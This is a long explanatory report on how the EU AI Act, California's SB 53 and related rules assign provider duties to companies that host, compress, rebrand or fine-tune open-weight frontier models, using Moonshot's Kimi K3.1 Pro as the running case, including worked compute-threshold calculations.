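# When hosting or fine-tuning a frontier AI model makes a company its regulated provider

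## The companies between a frontier model and its users, and the duties at stake

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It can write, program, read images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Lawmakers have begun to put duties on the companies that make such models. The European Union's AI Act places them on a model's "provider", California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places them on the "frontier developer", and China places them chiefly on the company that offers a generative AI service to the public.

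These labels are easy to apply when one company trains a model, runs it on its own machines and sells access to it. But many models now pass through several companies before they reach users. One company trains the model and publishes it for anyone to download, another runs it for paying customers, another retrains it for a special purpose, and another sells the finished product. Any of the later companies may have to work out whether the original developer's duties now apply to it.

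### From developer to user

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. To produce text, a computer converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. In training, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on an enormous amount of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

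Fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal contracts or good replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of copying examples. A program scores the attempts, and the training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Regulators count all this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total is the model's training compute.

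Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has passed through most of the stages between a frontier model and its users. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made it by giving Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, much more reinforcement learning.

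Moonshot knows what text went into the model, how much compute the training took and how the model did in tests. It could also shape the model before anyone else had it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Companies further down the chain can only retrain the weights they receive. Moonshot gave up most of its control on 4 November 2026, when it put the weights on Hugging Face, a US download site. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, noted of K3 that anyone with enough computing power can run the model without dealing with its maker.

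Hugging Face can see that someone has downloaded a model's files and can take down the model's page, but it can't see what people do with their copies.

K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) expect most firms to struggle to run so large a model themselves, which leaves the work to hosts. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* names Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean, Modal, Baseten and DeepInfra among the companies offering K3, and separates true hosts from resellers. A true host loads the weights onto its own chips, while a reseller passes its customers' requests to a company that runs the model. DigitalOcean, a true host, chose the hardware, tuned the software and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks.

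A host handles every question and answer on its machines, so it can log them, filter them or cut off a customer. It cannot see the original training data. Sometimes two companies are involved in hosting. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes customers of Microsoft's cloud reaching K3 through Fireworks.

How much the developer learns about this use depends on its contracts. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Wallstreetcn noted that the parties had not yet settled what usage data Moonshot would receive. A month later Amazon's Bedrock service began offering K3 under a revenue-sharing deal, according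 to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026).

A downstream modifier goes further than a host by changing the model's weights. The US company Cursor did this when it built its programming model, Composer 2, on a Chinese open-weight model. A modifier chooses the new training data, knows how much compute it has added, and can strengthen or remove the model's refusals. Its knowledge of the original training is limited to what the developer has published. Some modifiers never hold the weights, because hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service in which the customer sends the examples and the host does the training.

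The integrator comes next and builds the model into a product. Siemens, for instance, is putting Alibaba's Qwen into its software for managing industrial products, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026). An integrator writes the model's standing instructions, decides which tools and documents it can reach, and sees how customers behave. The user may not know whose model is inside the product. For example, Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a product to display the model's name only above 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue.

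The question of who is responsible for such a model has become pressing because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lower prices also attract Western firms. Huxiu reports that Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. European firms gained another reason to switch in June 2026, when a US export control briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline around the world, since a model that a company runs on its own hardware cannot be shut off from abroad. But the people who know how Moonshot made K3.1 Pro are in Beijing, and many of the people who can see what it is doing work for American cloud companies.

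### What a provider owes in the EU

Under the AI Act a provider is, roughly, whoever develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Frontier models clear that bar easily. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the provision, contains four basic duties:

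1. Write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, keep it current, and hand it to the authorities on request.
2. Give integrators the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from data mining.
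4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it.

The documentation has to cover the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. For the company that trained the model, this is mostly a matter of writing down what it knows. A host would find it much harder. If it had downloaded K3.1 Pro, it could read the architecture off the files and run its own tests, but it could not summarise training text it had never seen. A modifier whose changes are large enough to make it a provider (the Commission's rule of thumb is more than a third of the original training compute) has a lighter burden, because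 it need only document its own modification and the data it added.

Providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's highest class, have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can mean before the main training run starts. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. This work continues as long as the model is in use.

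The security duty is an awkward fit for open weights, because weights that anyone may download can't be stolen. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it must still meet all the duties while the Commission considers the argument.

Whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP line depends on how much text it was trained on as well as its size. Huxiu is therefore wrong to equate the line with a model of about 70 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per active weight per token of training text. By that rule, a model with 70 billion weights, all active, crosses the line only after about 24 trillion tokens. K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active weights, would cross it after about 16 trillion. That is an ordinary amount of text for a frontier model, and the estimate leaves out the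 compute used for reinforcement learning, so K3.1 Pro very probably belongs in the EU's highest class.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect them. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, so it has the later deadline if it reached the EU that month. K3 came out a year later, so the extension does not apply to it. K3.1 Pro does not qualify either, because the Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of the life of the same model. For the same reason, a provider that keeps improving a model from July 2025 keeps the 2027 deadline.

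A reform called the Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or border control, and 2 August 2028 for those used as safety components in products. These delays matter to integrators, but the dates for model providers did not change.

### The open-source exemption

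The EU exempts some providers from the first two duties, and from appointing a representative, if they release their model as open source. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this.

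The Commission reads the licence condition strictly. A licence may require users to credit the maker or to pass the model on under similar terms, and it may include proportionate safety restrictions. It fails the condition if it bans commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get a further licence. The payment condition covers more than an outright price. A provider loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site, requires users to buy support to get access, or requires them to hand over personal data for anything but security. Optional paid services don't affect the exemption, so a company can sell access through its own servers while the weights stay free.

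Moonshot's licences show how easily an open-weight model can miss these conditions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has traced how the terms tightened. Moonshot released K2 under the permissive MIT licence, adding only the requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. That is close to the attribution the Commission accepts. The K3 licence, reproduced on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, also requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The requirement for a separate agreement closely resembles the Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a licence.

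The licence hardly matters for K3, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, but it does matter for smaller models. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a plain MIT licence, and its weights and the required information are public, its provider owes only the copyright policy and the summary. Under terms like K3's, the provider would probably owe all four basic duties. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would owe all four plus the systemic-risk duties under any licence.

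### What a frontier developer owes in California

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It sets no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule. It applies to fewer companies than the EU rules do. A frontier developer is, in short, a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the same rule of thumb, K3.1 Pro would need the equivalent of about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. It could well be a model with systemic risk under the EU rules without being a frontier model under SB 53.

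The text of the Act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives every frontier developer two main duties. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act also bars frontier developers of any size from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and from punishing safety staff who report dangers.

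The heavier duties apply to developers whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk, secure unreleased weights and use outside assessors. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

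The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to developers above that revenue threshold. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish its transparency report and report incidents, but the state cannot seek those penalties if the developer does neither.

Incident reporting is also the part of California's scheme that works least well for open-weight models. The developer's 15 days to report start when it discovers the incident. If the model was running on someone else's servers, the host will often find out first, and SB 53 does not require a host that has trained no frontier model of its own to tell anyone.

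## Hosting someone else's model under the EU AI Act

A company that only runs someone else's model is almost never that model's provider under the EU AI Act, so it owes none of a provider's duties, however large it is or however much it earns from the model. It is less clear whether a host becomes a provider when it does something extra, such as compressing the model or selling it under a new name.

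Those hosts could face large fines if they misjudge whether they are providers. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the model's access to the EU market, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million for a developer with a turnover of €100 million and €6 billion for a cloud company with a turnover of €200 billion.

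### The elements of "provider"

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text of the Act, defines a provider as a company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company has to meet both conditions, and most hosts fail the first because they neither trained the model nor ordered it.

The Act does not define "develops", but training a model from scratch plainly counts. The words "has ... developed" also cover a company that orders a model from a contractor. Without them, a company could avoid the law by outsourcing the work.

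In EU law, "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it, whether paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions that an open-source release can count. A company that later supplies the same model makes it available again but does not place it on the market.

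It is unclear whether "first" applies to each copy of a model or to the model as a whole. For ordinary goods, the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, applies it to each item, so a manufacturer places each washing machine on the market separately. Copies of a model are identical and cost almost nothing to make, and if each one counted, a host might place the model on the market every time it loaded the weights onto a new server. But nearly all the Commission's examples depend on when the model itself first becomes available, which suggests that each model is placed on the market only once.

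The condition about names identifies the company that presents the model as its own. It makes little difference while everyone keeps the original name, but it becomes important when a host gives the model a new one. An older set of answers from the European Commission left this condition out of the definition. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the July 2026 reform did not change any of these definitions.

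### The Commission's examples

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the model's provider. A company that has a contractor develop a model and then puts it on the market itself is also the provider. If a consortium builds the model, the provider is usually the coordinator. Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro and uploaded it to Hugging Face, so Moonshot is its provider.

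The guidelines also list ways of placing a model on the market. A developer can offer it for download, copy it onto a customer's machines, or put it inside a chatbot or phone app. The developer can also offer it through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

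This list covers only the ways a model can reach the market. To be the model's provider, a company that uses one of them must also have developed the model or had it developed. Amazon therefore doesn't become a provider merely by adding a model to its Bedrock service.

When a company builds another company's model into a product, the Commission divides responsibility between the two companies. For example, Alibaba is responsible for its Qwen model, and Siemens is responsible for its industrial software that uses Qwen. A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot is responsible for both. According to the Commission, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market has no duties as a model provider and need not check whether the model's provider has complied.

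A host can become an integrator by adding components to a model, such as a user interface, that make it part of an AI system. A cloud company that offers only an API is supplying a model. If it adds a chat page where the public can try the model, it probably also provides an AI system, in which case it must make sure visitors know they are talking to a machine.

It can be hard to tell who provides an AI system on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) applies the Act's transparency rules to the site's demo applications, known as Spaces, as well as to models. Whoever builds a demo may have had no part in making the model. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) looked at image models that visitors could run through widgets on the models' Hugging Face pages. Hugging Face supplied the machines and switched the widgets on by default, while the models'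 owners could change the settings. The study found it "not trivial" to decide whether Hugging Face or the owners had to comply with the Act.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on model providers, and it follows the guidelines in doing so. A host that clearly fits one of the examples therefore faces little risk in practice.

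### Five hosts

The table applies the definition to five companies that offer models they did not train.

| Company | Developed the model or had it developed? | First to supply it in the EU? | Uses its own name? | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | No | No, the uploader is | No | No |
| US cloud selling an unmodified Chinese model | No | Usually not | No | No |
| Host that compresses the model | Only if compression makes a new model | Yes, for the compressed version | Usually not | Probably not |
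| Host that sells the model under its own brand | No | Usually not | Yes | Probably not |
| Company that commissions a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the Commission's example, the developer who uploads a model is its provider, and the site that hosts it for download is not. Hugging Face, which runs such a site, takes the same view in its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*.

A download site still has to obey other laws. In July 2026 the Commission was examining a report that accused Hugging Face of giving access to tools for making sexual abuse images (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The Commission pointed to parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect and to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, a site that stores users' uploads is generally not liable for illegal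 uploads it does not know about, provided it removes them quickly once it learns of them. The AI Act leaves this protection in place.

Amazon sells Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, unmodified through Bedrock. If Amazon offers K3 to a customer in Frankfurt, it supplies the model commercially in the EU, but it is not the provider. Amazon did not train K3, and sharing revenue from a finished model is different from commissioning its development. Moonshot had also released the weights before Bedrock offered the model, and the model keeps its own name.

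Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) similarly argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that it would not seem correct to call a cloud platform a provider if the model is on the market through other channels. Their reasoning leaves open whether the platform is a provider when the cloud is the only channel. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, supported the project behind the paper.

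Suppose a Chinese lab publishes no weights and gives its model only to a US cloud company, which then sells access in the EU. Read literally, the definition of a provider fits neither company, because the lab did not itself supply the model in the EU and the cloud company did not develop it. When a company instead integrates another developer's model into its own system, the Commission resolves the same problem by treating the developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. The Commission gives no matching example for a cloud company that sells only access to the model, but its stated aim that all general-purpose models used in the EU should comply applies equally, so the lab would probably be the provider.

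The position of a host that compresses a model is less certain. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at four. The smaller version is cheaper to run, but rounding the weights slightly changes the model's answers.

Meyers and colleagues explain that, under the guidelines, quantisation does not create a new model if the original provider does it or has it done. Moonshot seems to have quantised K3. If K3 has the same 2.8 trillion weights as K3.1 Pro, its 1.56 terabytes amount to about 4.5 bits per weight.

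A host that compresses a model on its own initiative does not have the same assurance. A company other than the developer counts as a provider if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission's rule of thumb for judging this is the training compute used. Simple quantisation uses almost none, so the host should fall far below the threshold. Its status would be less certain if rough compression made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests but left its capabilities intact, because the risk could then change a great deal with hardly any compute. The host can avoid most of this uncertainty by compressing the model at the developer's request, since it then acts on the developer's behalf.

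Rebranding is harder to judge. Suppose a host called Acme downloads K3, changes nothing and sells access to it as "Acme-1". Customers would naturally assume that Acme made the model. If Acme-1 were a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, Acme would also be its provider under the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, while the original provider loses that role but must still cooperate.

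The Act has a rebranding rule for high-risk systems but none for models. Lawmakers could have written one for models too, so the better reading is that Moonshot remains the provider and Acme does not become one. But none of the Commission's examples covers this case, and the result is awkward. Integrators have a right to documentation from the provider, yet Acme's customers would not know to ask Moonshot for it. To defend itself, Acme would also have to tell the AI Office that its model was really someone else's.

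A company that commissions a model is a provider if it sells the model under its own name. Suppose a telecoms company pays a lab €50 million to train a model, chooses the training data, receives exclusive rights and launches the model under its own brand. The telecoms company is the provider, even though the lab did the training. If it had paid the same sum for early access to a model the lab was building anyway, it would only be a customer.

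Between these extremes, the Commission asks under whose authority the lab trained the model, and counts contracts as one factor among several. Neither a clause naming the lab as the provider nor a cloud company's standard terms for the models it hosts would settle who the provider is, though the cloud company's terms can determine who pays when something goes wrong. Most providers now promise to cover certain legal claims over their models' outputs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but a customer that runs an open-weight model loses that protection.

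### No importers or distributors of models

As EU product law usually does, the AI Act gives duties to sellers of AI systems as well as their makers. An importer is a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available. If the system is high-risk, both must check that the provider has completed certain formalities, and must hold the system back if they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

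The roles of importer and distributor do not exist for models, because their definitions mention only AI systems. The law firm Freshfields reads the definitions the same way, and the Commission confirms that, for models, the Act regulates only the provider.

The difference can show up within one company. Suppose the German subsidiary of a US cloud company sells a Chinese tool for ranking job applicants and also sells access to the Chinese model inside it. The subsidiary will have an importer's duties for the tool once the rules for such high-risk systems apply in December 2027. But it doesn't have to check anything about the model, including whether the developer has published a summary of its training data or appointed a representative in the EU. If it learns that the developer has done neither, it still doesn't have to stop selling access.

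Enforcement is also directed at providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission must also act through the provider to have a model withdrawn. That works if the provider runs the model on its own servers. But Moonshot cannot recall the copies of K3 that other companies have already downloaded, and the Act gives the Commission no importer to act against instead.

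A host may still have a limited duty as a supplier. The Act requires companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on how they will share information and help it comply. Meyers and colleagues ask whether a model platform could be such a supplier. A cloud that runs K3 for a hospital's diagnostic tool arguably is one, because the tool cannot work without the cloud. It would then have to cooperate with that customer, but would have no general duty to make K3 safe. The AI Office planned to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

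### Whether hosts should have safety duties

The case for giving hosts duties of their own starts with their control over access. Meyers and colleagues note that a developer can supervise a model's use far more closely through an API than after a full release of the weights. After such a release, each host can supervise its own customers in this way. The large cloud companies already sell the tools to do so, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

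Hosts are also well placed to notice misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers of models with systemic risk usually cannot see the harms in a particular deployment, whereas a host handles the actual requests. But this premise is weaker than the one about control, because a host that has promised not to read its customers' data may see little more than the developer does.

Regulators can also reach the hosts. Moonshot is in Beijing, but the large cloud companies have offices, data centres and customers in the EU. Earlier proposals would have companies that sell computing power check their customers' identities and keep records when someone trains a large model. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that these companies could do the same when someone runs one.

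Concluding from these facts that hosts ought to have duties requires a principle about who should bear responsibility. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes allocating duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Hosts control access and earn a large share of the revenue. A cloud company would keep 70% if Moonshot received the 30% it was asking for. Teichmann also argues that once a developer has released its weights, the burden should shift to whoever takes the model and deploys it. His list of actors contains only model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but by his principles it should also include hosts.

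Hosts did not train the model, and Meyers and colleagues think that a platform whose main business is distribution probably could not fulfil many of a provider's obligations. That is a good reason not to treat hosts as providers, but it does not rule out narrower duties. A host can verify a customer's identity, act on a report of abuse or tell the developer about a serious incident without knowing what is in the training data. Meyers and colleagues also suggest that platforms could help spread news of incidents, vulnerabilities and updates.

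A host also cannot repeat the developer's risk assessment, because it knows too little about the training. The number of models is another problem. Microsoft's catalogue held more than 1,700 when Meyers and colleagues wrote, and one tester spending a week on each would need about 33 years. But only a small share of those models are likely to be in the EU's highest class, and the host could rely on the developer's assessment for these. If the developer supplied none, the host would have to test the model itself or drop it. Some supporters of host duties would welcome the pressure this puts on developers.

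A duty to watch for misuse could also conflict with the Digital Services Act, which bars authorities from requiring online intermediaries to monitor everything their users store or transmit. This clearly protects a download site. Whether it protects a cloud company running a model is less clear, because the model writes the answers, not the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws this distinction for India, whose similar protection is unlikely to cover a company when its own model composes the statement. A duty to respond to reports would avoid the conflict in either case.

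The most serious objection to host duties is that users can take open weights elsewhere. *Beyond Training* warns that rules aimed only at the largest clouds would leave the use of open-weight models elsewhere ungoverned, and concludes that relying on such intermediaries is necessary but not enough. The objection is weaker for larger models. K3's 1.56 terabytes would need twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. A user refused by the large clouds would probably have to find a smaller or foreign host, which could also refuse. A 50-gigabyte model fits on one such chip, which anyone can rent or buy, so host duties would do little to stop a determined user.

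## The EU's one-third compute test for companies that modify a model

The EU rarely treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as a provider. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Below that threshold, the company still cannot argue, as a host can, that it only passes on another company's work, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

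Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Suppose a law firm retrains a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of contracts. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, this takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much.

The test is much stricter for a company that cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. In that case, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which for a very large model can be one-fiftieth of the threshold based on the developer's actual compute.

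### From a significant change to one third

According to recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one. But the Act does not settle when this happens or who then has to comply, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes. The European Commission tried to answer both questions in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its July 2025 guidelines.

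Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. A significant change in any one of these is enough. The Commission compares this with the Blue Guide, under which an overhaul meant to change a product's performance, purpose or type may create a new product.

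A company would struggle to apply that standard by itself, so the Commission added the one-third test as an "indicative criterion". CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, also treats significant change as the core of the test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The Commission goes further in its short online summary, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold.

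The difference matters to a company that stays below the one-third compute threshold but still changes the model substantially. The summary suggests that such a company does not become a provider. The guidelines strongly support that conclusion, but they leave room for a case-by-case assessment, and a court could apply the underlying standard directly.

A company can also exceed the one-third threshold without becoming a provider of a general-purpose model. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which is too narrow to count as general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a company that retrained a general-purpose model until it could only transcribe speech would probably fall outside these rules.

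The Commission gives three reasons for expecting a modification above a third to matter:

- Authorities and integrators may need to know how the model has changed, which justifies new documentation.
- The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which justifies a copyright policy and a public summary for that data.
- If the original model has systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

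These reasons support drawing a line somewhere, but they do not explain why the line is at a third rather than a quarter or a half. The Commission took advice from a pool of experts who worked on compute thresholds and model classification from September 2024 to June 2025, according to its in-house research service (JRC, 2025).

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications exceed the one-third threshold today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". During the 2025 consultation on a draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission's AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to make a company the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects the number of such providers to grow as companies use more compute for modifications.

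The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as experience accumulates but does not appear to have revised them yet. The official download page (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025) dates them to 18 July 2025 and shows no later version. Mayer Brown dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, apparently by mistake. As of 28 April 2026, the AI Office's FAQ gave the same one-third test and fixed numbers.

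### Why the threshold depends on the original model

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would be simpler, since every modifier could compare its compute with the same number.

Write P for the number of weights, D for the number of tokens in the original training and d for the number of tokens in the modification. If the modifier retrains the whole model, its share of the original compute is

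(6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D.

The number of weights cancels out, so for this kind of training, a modifier exceeds a third of the developer's compute when it trains on more than a third as much text as the developer did.

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP if the model has 7 billion weights and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP if it has 70 billion. A modifier reaches either threshold after training on 5 trillion tokens. With a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a modifier would reach it after about 790 billion tokens for the smaller model and about 79 billion for the larger one. The Commission wanted to treat models of different sizes equally. It also argues that the lower threshold for small models should not discourage anyone from modifying them, since modifying a small model also takes less compute.

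Whether the share of compute is a good measure of how much a model has changed is a separate and more disputed matter.

### What counts as training compute

To apply the test, a company needs to know how much compute the original training used and how much its own modification used. The annex to the guidelines defines what counts toward each amount, and the definition depends on the kind of model.

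For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute includes only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it is cumulative and generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer must also use the cumulative count to check whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

| Computation | Part of the cumulative count? |
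|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training existing weights that a company merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model or another auxiliary model | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
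| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a program, usually another model, has produced. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

In distillation, a company trains one model to imitate another, known as the parent. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the company must count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent itself. Suppose a parent with 100 billion active weights took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, because generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. Training a model of 10 billion weights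 on those tokens adds 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The new model's cumulative compute is then about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the parent's.

Which of the two definitions applies can also change the result of the one-third test. Suppose a developer trained an ordinary model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier spends 8 × 10^23 FLOP updating its weights and another 4 × 10^23 generating private training data. Only the updates count, so the modifier has used 27% of the original compute and is not a provider.

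If every number is ten times larger, the original model has 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the systemic-risk class, where the compute used to generate data also counts. The modifier has then used 40% of the original model's compute and is a provider, although it has done the same work in the same proportions. This assumes that the modifier counts its own compute by the definition that applies to the original model. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, but otherwise the company would be comparing two different quantities.

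Reinforcement learning makes the narrower definition hard to apply, because the model must generate many attempts before training can adjust its weights. For a model with systemic risk, the compute used to generate the attempts clearly counts, since it contributes to the model's capabilities. For an ordinary model, a company could argue that only the later adjustment updates the weights. The AI Office could reply that the adjustment depends on the attempts. The guidelines do not settle the point, which can matter a great deal when a model generates far more text than it learns from.

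The Commission accepts any method of estimating the compute and describes two. One uses the model's architecture and multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large models, this comes to six FLOP per weight per token, but the Commission gives that shortcut only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, so entering 2.8 trillion would overstate its compute by a factor of about 27.

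The other method estimates compute from hardware use. A company multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of each chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second perform about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Lower-precision operations, such as those on 8-bit numbers, count the same as any others.

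The provider must document its assumptions and judge, as best it can, that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin leaves a lot of uncertainty near the threshold. If a modifier estimates its share at 30%, and both its own number and the developer's are off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 16% or as high as 56%. A modifier can be sure that its share is below a third only if its estimate is below about 18%.

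### When nobody has published the original figure

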